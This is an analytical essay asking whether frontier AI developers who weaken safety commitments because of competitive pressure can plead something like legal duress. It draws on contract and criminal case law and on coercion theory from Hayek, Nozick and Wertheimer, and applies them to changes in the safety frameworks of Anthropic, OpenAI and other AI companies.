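# Duress as a model for competitive pressure on AI developers

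## What a plea of duress does in contract and in criminal law

In law, duress is pressure so improper or so severe that courts treat acts done under it differently from acts done freely. English law and the legal systems descended from it recognise duress mainly in contract, where someone who signed under duress can ask a court to set the contract aside, and in criminal law, where someone who committed a crime under duress can plead it as a defence. *Canadian Contractual Duress and Criminal Duress* (Chapman, 2012) traces the idea to an edict of the Roman emperor Hadrian that denied legal force to acts done through fear, if the fear would move even a resolute man.

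Some companies that build advanced AI now make a similar plea outside the courts, saying that competitors leave them no choice but to weaken a safety commitment. The following invented case is an example.

Developer A builds one of the world's most capable AI models. Its published safety policy calls for tests that will take eight more weeks, but a rival will release a comparable model in two weeks. Developer A's managers expect the company to lose a fifth of its revenue and a funding round if they wait, so they cut the tests short and release the model. It then harms people who never bought it, never worked for the company and had no say in the release. When they ask why, the company replies that the competition left it no choice.

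Developer A is a frontier developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, like the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The policy it cut short is a safety framework, a published document that sets out which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of capability. Its managers felt competitive pressure, the prospect of losing customers, funds, staff or influence to rivals that move faster. Nobody at the rival company asked Developer A to skip its tests, and perhaps nobody there knew about them.

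This report uses the two legal doctrines as models for moral judgment. They do not predict how a court would rule on Developer A, because it may have committed no crime and has signed no contract that it wants to undo. They are useful because judges have had to work out, case by case, when pressure should count in someone's favour and against whom.

### Excuse and justification

"We had no choice" can be offered as a justification or as an excuse. *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner, illustrates the difference with two answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" One person replies that the other man was strangling him. He is offering a justification, since he holds that hitting was, all things considered, the right thing to do. Another replies that the man had been goading him all afternoon and he finally lost his temper. He is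 offering an excuse, since he concedes that hitting was wrong and asks people to see it as an understandable human reaction. Gardner distinguishes both from someone who blames a new medicine and says he had no idea what he was doing, because that person denies responsibility altogether.

Developer A can argue that releasing was right, because a less careful rival would otherwise have taken the market and done more damage. That is a justification, and it depends on whether releasing really led to less harm. Or it can argue that releasing was wrong, but that nobody could fairly have expected a company in its position to hold out. That is an excuse, and duress is usually classed as one. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Consultation Paper on Duress and Necessity* (2006) provisionally recommended keeping it as an excuse, on the ground that the act remains a crime but it would be unfair to hold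 responsible a person who had so little choice. A company that pleads an excuse therefore has to admit that releasing was wrong, and saying only "we had no choice" does not admit this.

In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), recounted in J. C. Smith's *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether necessity was a justification or an excuse. Smugglers were carrying cannabis by sea from Colombia towards Alaska when their ship developed engine trouble in bad weather. They put into a sheltered bay on the Canadian coast, ran onto a rock and unloaded the cargo for fear that the ship would capsize. Prosecutors charged them with importing the drug, and they pleaded necessity, arguing that breaking the law was the lesser evil. Justice Dickson, for the majority, would not accept necessity as a justification, because judges would then have to decide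 whether a statute was worth obeying in the circumstances, and no legal system could let people break the law whenever they thought it conflicted with some higher good. He allowed it only as an excuse, for which "praise is indeed not bestowed but pardon is", and only in real emergencies.

Dickson's worry also applies outside the courtroom. If "better us than them" justifies skipping a safety test, every frontier developer can conclude that it is justified, and each has an interest in doing so.

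Smith had doubts about how sharp the line between justification and excuse is. Dickson had also described a Good Samaritan who speeds an accident victim to hospital as acting rightfully, which is hard to reconcile with his view that necessity always leaves the act wrongful. English judges had long used "justified" and "excused" as synonyms, since a successful defendant goes free either way. But Smith did think it important which question a court asks. A court that asks whether anyone is ever justified in killing an innocent person to save his own life will tend to answer no, but it may answer differently if it asks whether everyone who does so deserves condemnation as a murderer. In Smith's view, allowing a defence does not mean approving of the act. The outsiders in the invented case could likewise think the release indefensible and still have to consider how much blame it deserves.

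### Undoing a bargain

Economic duress is the part of contract law that deals with commercial pressure, and a party who proves it can have the contract set aside. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the judges agreed that the pressure must be illegitimate, cause the agreement and leave the pressured party no reasonable alternative.

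Lord Hodge, who gave the lead judgment of the UK Supreme Court, described an earlier case in which the plea succeeded. A firm had hired a cargo ship, the Cenk Kaptanoglu, to carry scrap metal to buyers in China, who had fixed a shipment date. The owners broke the agreement and hired the ship out to somebody else, but they promised a substitute vessel and full compensation, so the firm did not look for another ship. The Chinese buyers then insisted on a lower price for the late cargo. With time running out, the owners made a final offer of the substitute ship at a discount well short of the firm's loss, on condition that the firm gave up all its claims over the delay. The firm accepted under protest. Arbitrators later held that it could cancel the waiver, and in 2012 a High Court judge upheld their decision.

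The result put the two sides back where they had stood before the waiver. The firm could again claim damages from the owners, and nobody outside the bargain lost anything. Under the general remedy Chapman describes, victims recover what they handed over, in kind or in money, and must give back what they received. The firm did not have to show that it had never agreed. Lord Diplock, whom Lord Hodge cites, explained that courts treat the victim's consent as revocable when the other side obtained it by pressure that the law does not regard as legitimate.

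### Answering for harm to someone else

A defendant who pleads duress in a criminal court has usually hurt a person who had no part in the threat. The House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005) is typical in this respect. Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend, by Hasan's account, had a reputation as a violent drug dealer and had boasted to him of three murders. Hasan said that the boyfriend and another man ambushed him outside his home and told him to steal money from a safe in a particular house, or he and his family would come to harm. The other man drove him there and gave him a knife. Hasan broke in but could not open or remove the safe. A jury convicted him of aggravated burglary, and he received nine years in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it.

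If the plea had succeeded, Hasan would have gone free, without any gain to the householder or loss to the boyfriend. A criminal court uses duress only to decide whether to convict the person who did the harm, not to cancel an agreement or return property.

English judges limit the plea strictly. The threat must be one of death or serious injury, severe enough to overcome a person of ordinary firmness. The same limits apply to duress of circumstances, where the danger arises from a situation rather than from somebody's demand. According to the Law Reform Commission, Lord Bingham reasoned in *Hasan* that a successful plea clears the defendant completely although the victim is usually morally innocent, so where the judges had a policy choice, he favoured tightening the conditions over relaxing them. The Commission similarly inferred that, because the accused has injured an innocent person, society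 may expect people to resist threats below a certain severity.

Contract law accepts a plea of duress more readily than criminal law does, even though a criminal defendant has far more to lose than a disappointed trader. In an 1887 passage that Chapman quotes, a Georgia court called the pressure needed to set aside a contract "a mere trifle" beside the pressure needed to escape punishment. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, on whom Chapman relies, explains the difference by who bears the loss. Releasing someone from a contract made under threat puts the loss back on the person who made the threat, while excusing a crime committed under threat leaves the loss with the victim, who threatened nobody. Chapman's survey gives this some support, since in most of the contract cases she examined, courts were rather unwilling to set an agreement aside once an innocent third party was involved.

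### Where Developer A's plea fits

Contract law would fit Developer A if its main investor had threatened to withdraw unless the company signed over a block of shares on terrible terms. Developer A could then seek to undo its bargain with the investor. In the case as it stands, the rival has taken nothing from Developer A under any agreement, so it has nothing to give back. Developer A owes its explanation to the outsiders it harmed. It is asking them to blame it less, or not at all, for that harm, which puts it in roughly the position Hasan was in with the householder.

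The pressure, however, resembles that in the contract cases. Losing a fifth of revenue and a funding round is much closer to what the scrap-metal firm feared than to what Hasan said he feared. This kind of pressure also raises the question of whether a threat is legitimate. Wertheimer observes, in Chapman's account, that criminal courts don't need to ask this, because coercing someone into a crime is always unlawful. Contract judges must ask it routinely, because hard pressure is a normal part of business and most of what rivals do to one another is lawful.

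Developer A therefore wants a plea that covers financial pressure, as in contract law, and that holds against strangers, as in criminal law. Wertheimer's argument is a serious obstacle to having both. Judges in contract cases can take commercial pressure seriously because the loss goes back to whoever applied it, whereas in Developer A's case the loss stays with outsiders.

The company might reply that it will pay for the damage. Smith gives an example that supports this reply. Dan uses force on Peter because he honestly but wrongly believes that Peter is attacking somebody. A criminal court should acquit Dan, since he does not deserve punishment. A civil court may still order him to pay damages, because he ought to bear the loss rather than a perfectly innocent person, certainly if he was careless. Smith was writing about mistakes, not pressure, but a person who acts under pressure can also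 have an excuse and still owe compensation. If Developer A compensated strangers for their whole loss, its request for leniency would look much less like an attempt to make them bear it. But it would still have exposed them to a risk that they never accepted, and money cannot repair some injuries.

Moral judgment also allows more answers than a jury's choice to convict or acquit. Outside the law, as Gardner points out, guilt and excuses both come in degrees. The nearest equivalent in court is mitigation, where a defence that failed at trial can still reduce the sentence. The outsiders could therefore still blame Developer A, but less than a company that skipped its tests out of laziness.

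They could also give weight to pressures that English criminal courts ignore. In *Distinctive Duress*, the philosopher Craig Agule describes Abra, a good mother in a peaceful country with few economic prospects, who submits fraudulent papers to move her children to the front of an emigration queue. She acts wrongly, because the other families in the queue have just as much at stake. But she overlooks them because of the special attention to her own children that makes her a good parent, and Agule argues that people who go wrong in this way should still have a defence of duress. Developer A's managers might say something similar about their staff and investors, but it is much harder to believe that loyalty to a company earns the same allowance as a mother's care.

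## What AI developers say competition forces them to do

Developer A is invented, but real companies have given similar replies. The fullest comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise and gave the likely behaviour of its competitors as a main reason.

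### The promise Anthropic withdrew

That promise was a pause commitment, under which a developer stops training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards came in tiers, and more capable models needed stricter tiers, with better protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic put the third tier into effect in May 2025 and left the higher ones largely undefined.

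The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company will keep its existing protections against its models being used to make chemical and biological weapons. It recommends much stronger security against theft by state-backed attackers, but does not commit to providing that alone. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but lowered none of its existing ones.

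The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the main argument for the change. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, which developers could solve together but none can solve alone, because the danger from AI depends on what all of them do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful would "set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could become less safe as a result. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up its pause commitment because of pressure it expected, and anyone who accepts the plea of duress here has to accept that a danger can support the plea before it arrives.

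According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* magazine that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the change. It said its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. It also said that the political mood had shifted towards economic growth and away from regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models.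 It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

That last reason, impossibility, depends on the argument from competition. A company that cannot build a safeguard can still decline to train the model that needs it. Anthropic rejects this option because of what it expects its rivals to do in the meantime.

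### When Anthropic would still hold back

An appendix to Version 3.4 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. Two of them concern models that it calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

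If instead competitors have such models too, and Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor can make that strong argument for its own, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can.

Under the appendix, Anthropic will also make a serious effort to catch up if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. The company does not promise to delay anything while it catches up.

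Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a rival that is close behind and careless, which is the case Developer A pleads. For situations outside the appendix, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, a statement it added to the policy in April 2026. But if the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors and say how far the comparison influenced the decision. It must also set out the benefits of staying at the frontier and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve. These rules make it harder to plead competition, but Anthropic's own governing bodies decide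 whether the plea succeeds.

The old policy also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through its earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then make the case to the US government for regulation. The pause commitment was therefore always conditional on paper, although many people read it as binding.

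The 2023 wording is close to legal necessity, since it requires an imminent catastrophe and a reason to think that breaking the rule would help avert it. By 2024, a competitor with weaker safeguards was enough to justify lowering safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic reversed its starting point in 2026. It used to start with strict safeguards and lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts with more modest safeguards and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind.

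### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers had clauses similar to Anthropic's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them compared the danger of their own models with that of competitors' models. This comparison is one way to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it.

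OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025, in the "marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

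OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework to classify a new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The competitor clause was therefore still part of the rules OpenAI was applying that autumn.

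Google DeepMind went in the other direction, at least in its wording. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

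Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they assess whether a model is dangerous at all. Meta treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. Microsoft looks at what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, and Amazon asks whether it gives a material advantage over what is publicly available. A company that uses such a test may never need to plead competition as an excuse for breaking its own rules, because a dangerous model doesn't cross the threshold if an equally dangerous one is already on the market.

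### Three claims in one plea

These texts contain three different claims, and the companies often run them together.

One justification developers give for continuing is that pausing would make the world less safe. This is by far the most prominent argument in Anthropic's policy. For it to hold, rivals must carry on without strong safeguards and gain ground because Anthropic stops, Anthropic must lose its ability to do safety research as a result, and that loss must do more harm than the models Anthropic would otherwise have held back. The policy asserts the earlier steps with some confidence, but says only that the outcome "could" be a less safe world. The comparison of harms is the hardest step to establish.

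OpenAI's clause rests on a more modest version of the same claim. OpenAI says that in some circumstances weaker safeguards would add no meaningful risk, not that they would make anyone safer. This may be easier to prove, but it is a weaker answer to people who get hurt. The outsiders in the invented case would gain little from hearing that a rival's model might have hurt somebody too.

Another claim is that the company could not survive a pause. This would be an excuse, and it is the claim that most naturally fits a comparison with duress, but it hardly appears in the official documents. Williams and colleagues note that none of the safety frameworks explicitly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason, although they think companies may well have it in mind. Anthropic does fear losing ground, but the reason given in its policy is the harm this would do to safety research and the public.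 The remark to *TIME* sounds more like an excuse, but its complaint is that unilateral promises make no sense, which is a weaker claim than that the company couldn't withstand the consequences of keeping one.

Companies have a reason to avoid the excuse of duress, since it concedes that the act was wrong. A developer that said "we knew we should have waited, but we could not face the losses" would make a damaging admission to customers, regulators and anyone it had injured. It would be much more comfortable arguing that going ahead was best for everybody.

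The remaining claim is that a promise the company would not keep is worse than no promise. Williams and Freund's qualified support for Anthropic rests mainly on this claim. They see three options. Anthropic could honour its commitment to pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use its exception, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency instead.

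That may be a good reason to rewrite a policy, but it neither justifies nor excuses releasing a dangerous model. If Developer A had withdrawn its testing rule a month before the release, it would not have misled anyone about its plans, but the release would have been no safer and the outsiders would have suffered the same injuries.

In their own texts, the companies rely most on the justification, while outside defenders of the change rely most on the argument from honesty. The developers mostly argue as the smugglers in *Perka* did, which raises Justice Dickson's worry about letting each party judge its own case. If the justification fails, the company's only remaining defense is an excuse based on pressure, even if it has not pleaded one.

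### Objections, and Karnofsky's reply

Williams and colleagues argue that the facts needed for this justification are difficult to establish. To justify relaxing a safeguard because of a rival, a developer has to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguard would not raise the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Some safeguards can't be seen from outside, and companies keep others secret.

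Even with perfect information, the total risk may rise. Some dangers, such as harm to users' mental health, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Two models with slightly different abilities can also do more damage together than either alone. If several companies have the same kind of clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards at once. Each company could also make small reductions that nobody notices until they have added up. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

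Williams and Freund worry that without its pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have had consequences for the company. A real pause might also have convinced governments that the danger was serious. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the change than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

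Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered such objections in a blog post on the day of the change, speaking for himself. He had helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy, and he denied that a voluntary pause by one company had ever been a central aim. He thought a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doubted that anyone could define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise about them.

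Karnofsky also argued that the old commitment had distorted the company's judgment, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a requirement for safeguards that Anthropic could not realistically build within a couple of years. Its staff were therefore under pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. This is a serious point in favour of the rewrite, but it also suggests that Anthropic was weak under pressure, since a company determined to pause would have had no reason to bias its findings.

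Karnofsky conceded that the original policy had given too strong an impression of a unilateral promise, and he regretted it. Williams and Freund are more critical, writing that people took the commitment to be binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some people now doubt its new promises as well.

He also doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's actions six months later partly tested that view. The company suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability at which its framework required it to pause development. According to Axios, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development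 over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Still, a developer under heavy competition did hold back part of its work alone, at least briefly, which makes it harder to say that competition leaves no room to do so.

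*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, objects that Anthropic will presumably judge the strength of its own safety argument, and that readers who trust Anthropic to do this might not trust OpenAI, Google or Meta. Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. Karnofsky replied to worries of this kind that the policies had always depended on people inside the companies who took them seriously. He hoped other developers would feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports, but admitted that nothing in the policy's text would make a company write good ones.

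The most direct objection to a company's plea of competitive pressure concerns what it has done to escape that pressure. Contract judges deny relief to someone who had a reasonable alternative to giving in. Anthropic says that only joint action can solve the problem, and Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, the company should be pressing harder for strong regulation than it appears to be. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation did not look likely and that lawmakers more readily require practices companies have already adopted. Both claims may be true, but a company that relies on them also has to show that it tried to secure regulation.

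Developers have since sought a joint solution more openly. By August 2026 all the frontier companies had signed a letter on pacing AI development, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the laboratories to act collectively and for governments to change the laboratories' incentives. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a December post in which the company's leaders argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and proposed that all laboratories show their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. OpenAI has not yet said exactly where the first limit should be or how a developer would qualify to pass it.

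## The view that competition is not duress because nobody makes a threat

A simpler objection to these pleas, whatever a company has done to secure regulation, is that duress requires somebody to make a threat and somebody to give in to it. Anthropic's competitors have kept building and selling their models, as Anthropic has, and none of them has threatened Anthropic to make it weaken its safety rules. On this view, a developer that cuts a safeguard to keep up may feel that it has no choice, but nobody is coercing it.

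Contract law gives this objection its best support, because judges regularly decide whether to release companies from agreements they made under commercial pressure.

### A travel agent with no way out

Economic duress requires illegitimate pressure, causation and the lack of a reasonable alternative. Only the first was in dispute in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*, the leading English decision.

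Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent that sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on the only airline that flew there directly from the UK. By 2012 several agents were complaining that the airline had not paid them commission, and some had sued. On 14 September the airline gave Times Travel notice that it would end their contract at the end of October. Three days later it cut the agent's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60. The contract permitted both steps. The trial judge found that the smaller allocation would have put the agent out of business if it had lasted much longer.

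On 24 September the airline offered a new contract under which Times Travel would get its tickets back if it gave up all its claims to unpaid commission. One of Times Travel's two directors had seen a draft earlier that month, but the airline had refused to let him take a copy to a lawyer. Times Travel signed. The largest claim it gave up was for about £1.2 million before interest, and the trial judge later held that the airline had owed it that type of commission.

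When the case reached the UK Supreme Court, the airline accepted that its threats had caused the agent to sign and that the agent had no reasonable alternative. Times Travel still lost, because all five judges thought the pressure legitimate. Lord Hodge said that English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule that protects the weaker party just because it is weaker. A monopoly supplier may refuse to deal or insist on harsh terms, and if that is a problem, Parliament must address it. A company also cannot escape a contract merely because it feared the financial consequences of refusing.

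Times Travel faced ruin and signed away a good claim, but its plea of duress failed, so lack of choice alone is not enough for duress.

### When a lawful threat counts

The airline had threatened only lawful acts, so Times Travel had to rely on lawful act duress, a form of economic duress. The judges agreed that lawful act duress exists and is rare in business, but they disagreed about how to recognise it.

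Lord Hodge, with whom three of the others agreed, looked at the conduct of the party applying the pressure. He found that English courts had accepted the plea in two kinds of case. In the first, someone uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In the 1860s, for example, a bank let a father understand that it might prosecute his son for forgery unless he took on the son's debts. In the second, someone who is open to a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into having to abandon it, as the owners of the Cenk Kaptanoglu did by misleading the scrap-metal firm. The airline had used its monopoly harshly, but Lord Hodge did not think it had done anything comparable.

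Lord Burrows asked instead whether the demand was justified. In his view, a demand that someone drop a claim is unjustified if the party making it has deliberately made the other more vulnerable and does not genuinely believe that it has a defence to the claim. He thought the airline met the first condition by cutting the tickets, but not the second, because the trial judge had found that it honestly, though wrongly, believed it no longer owed the main commission. If Times Travel had proved bad faith, Lord Burrows would have let it undo the contract, but Lord Hodge would still have ruled against it.

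They disagreed in the same way about *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). Gallaher, England's only distributor of some popular cigarette brands, delivered a consignment to the wrong CTN warehouse, and thieves took it before anyone could move it. Gallaher believed that CTN bore the risk, demanded the price of £17,000 and threatened to withdraw credit from future sales. CTN paid, then sued to get the money back. It lost in the Court of Appeal, which attached great importance to Gallaher's honest belief that CTN owed the money. By then Gallaher knew it had been wrong but still had not repaid CTN. Lord Burrows thought CTN should have won if Gallaher had known, when it demanded the money, that CTN didn't owe it. Lord Hodge thought a dishonest demand backed by market power was not enough without further reprehensible conduct.

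The disagreement between Lord Burrows and Lord Hodge matters a good deal to someone facing a dishonest supplier, but hardly at all to a developer with fast competitors. Lord Burrows needs a demand to assess, and Lord Hodge needs conduct by which one side sets out to extract an agreement from the other. A competitor that releases a model early makes no demand of the developer and isn't trying to extract an agreement from it.

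Both judges were also cautious because they feared that a loose doctrine would leave companies unsure whether their contracts would hold. Lord Hodge quoted, with approval, a scholar who admitted that the narrow approach leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked". The worry about contracts doesn't apply to people deciding how much to blame a company, so they can take account of pressure that a contract judge would ignore. But they can't cite these cases as authority for calling competition duress.

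### The stress of business conditions

American courts have a rule that fits Developer A even more closely. A company cannot plead duress merely because hard business conditions drove it into a bad bargain, unless the other party was responsible for those conditions.

*Hackley v. Headley* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1881) is an early example. Headley had cut logs for buyers who disputed how much they owed him. They offered less than he claimed and told him to sue if he was not satisfied. He took the money because he faced financial ruin without it. Justice Cooley held that this was not duress. Otherwise, he reasoned, the same settlement would bind a rich creditor but not a poor one, even if the debtor had treated both the same way.

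A century later, in *Selmer Co. v. Blakeslee-Midwest Co.* (1983), Selmer, a building subcontractor, claimed $120,000 for extra costs, and the contractor would pay only $67,000. Selmer was desperate for cash and accepted. Judge Richard Posner, on the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the settlement and quoted the rule that "the mere stress of business conditions" is not duress where the defendant did not cause them. He also explained that courts refuse to enforce promises made under threat in order to make threats less profitable. The reason is not that such promises are involuntary, since someone with a gun to his head may be very eager to promise.

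Posner's explanation is a strong argument against a plea based on competition. If a court refuses to enforce a promise made at gunpoint, robbers have less reason to make such threats. Excusing Developer A for cutting its tests doesn't discourage any threat, because nobody made one, and it may well encourage other developers to cut theirs.

The exception applied in *Totem Marine Tug & Barge v. Alyeska Pipeline Service Co.* (1978). Totem was shipping materials for the Alaska pipeline when Alyeska ended the contract. Totem billed Alyeska for roughly $260,000 to $300,000, but its creditors were pressing and it settled for $97,500 to avoid bankruptcy. The Alaska Supreme Court sent the case to trial because a jury could find that Alyeska had deliberately withheld money it knew it owed in order to force the settlement.

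Competitors differ from Alyeska in two ways, even if their haste, like Alyeska's conduct, created the conditions a developer complains of. Alyeska allegedly withheld money it owed Totem, whereas competitors don't owe the developer a market free of competitive pressure. Alyeska also gained from the settlement that followed, whereas competitors gain nothing from the developer's skipped tests and may lose by them, because an early release gives them a stronger competitor sooner.

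### Hayek, Nozick and Wertheimer on coercion

Philosophers have defended the same distinction without relying on the needs of commerce. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), defined coercion as control over another person's circumstances that makes him serve the controller's ends to avoid something worse. It requires a threat of harm and an intention to bring about particular conduct. Market pressure lacks this intention. Customers who move to a cheaper shop harm the owner of the more expensive one, but they aren't trying to make him do anything. Hayek applied this even to a man who takes a badly paid job from the only employer who will have him because his family would otherwise starve. In Hayek's view nobody coerces this man, and the effect on his freedom is like that of a natural disaster.

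Hayek did allow for coercion by a monopolist. His example was the owner of a spring in an oasis, where people had settled expecting that they could always buy water at a reasonable price. If the other springs dried up, the owner could make the settlers do almost anything. A company that controlled something every AI developer needed, such as the most advanced chips, might be in that position. But a competing developer controls nothing that Developer A needs to finish its tests.

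The comparison with a natural disaster explains why competitors are not coercing anyone, but it is also a problem for this view, because natural disasters sometimes excuse people. The smugglers in *Perka* blamed the weather and a failing engine, and the court did not reject their plea on the ground that nobody had threatened them.

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) distinguishes threats from offers. Both take the form "if you do this, I will do that". Nozick compared the proposed consequence with what would otherwise happen in the normal or morally expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if the consequence would leave the person worse off, and an offer if it would leave them better off. In one of his examples, a drug dealer refuses to make his usual sale to an addict unless the addict beats somebody up. The addict had good reason to expect the usual sale, so this is a threat.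 If a dealer the addict had never bought from proposed the same exchange, it would be an offer, though a wicked one.

By this measure, investors who say they will invest in Developer A only if it releases its model soon are making an offer, provided they had not already promised the money. If the managers refused, they would be no worse off than if the investors had never made the offer. They would miss out on money they wanted but had no right to expect.

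Competitors usually make no proposal at all, a situation Nozick discussed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry, and who all rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The most popular two marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last woman can marry the last man or stay single, and she may dislike both options. Nozick held that her choice is still voluntary because the others acted within their rights. In his view, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. Philosophers such as G. A. Cohen disagree, and hold that lawful conduct can also force a choice.

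Even if Nozick was right, his test protects competitors only while they act within their rights. A company has a right to sell a safe product that takes Developer A's customers, but it is much less clear that it has a right to release a model that exposes millions of people to serious danger. Anthropic's policy describes a competitor of the second kind. Developer A could then argue that someone else's wrongdoing had narrowed its choices. The competitor could say the same about Developer A, though, and if each relied on the other's recklessness, both would have an excuse and the public would bear the risk from both.

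Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) argues that a person is coerced only if someone has made them a wrongful proposal and that proposal has left them no acceptable choice but to go along with it. A patient who agrees to an operation to save her life has no acceptable alternative, but she is not under duress because the surgeon does no wrong by offering to operate. Developer A does not meet the condition of a wrongful proposal, even if its competitor is reckless. The competitor may be wronging the public, but it has not proposed anything to Developer A.

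Wertheimer's tests are the most useful of the three accounts here because they separate how bad someone's options are from what another person did to them. But all three are accounts of coercion, and a person can have an excuse without having been coerced. The accounts show that Developer A cannot blame its competitor for coercing it, but they don't settle whether anyone could have expected Developer A to do better.

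### Developer A's plea, element by element

If Developer A claimed to be a victim of economic duress, it would have most trouble showing illegitimate pressure, because its rival has made no demand and deceived nobody. Lord Hodge would find no reprehensible conduct, and Lord Burrows would find no demand whose honesty he could question.

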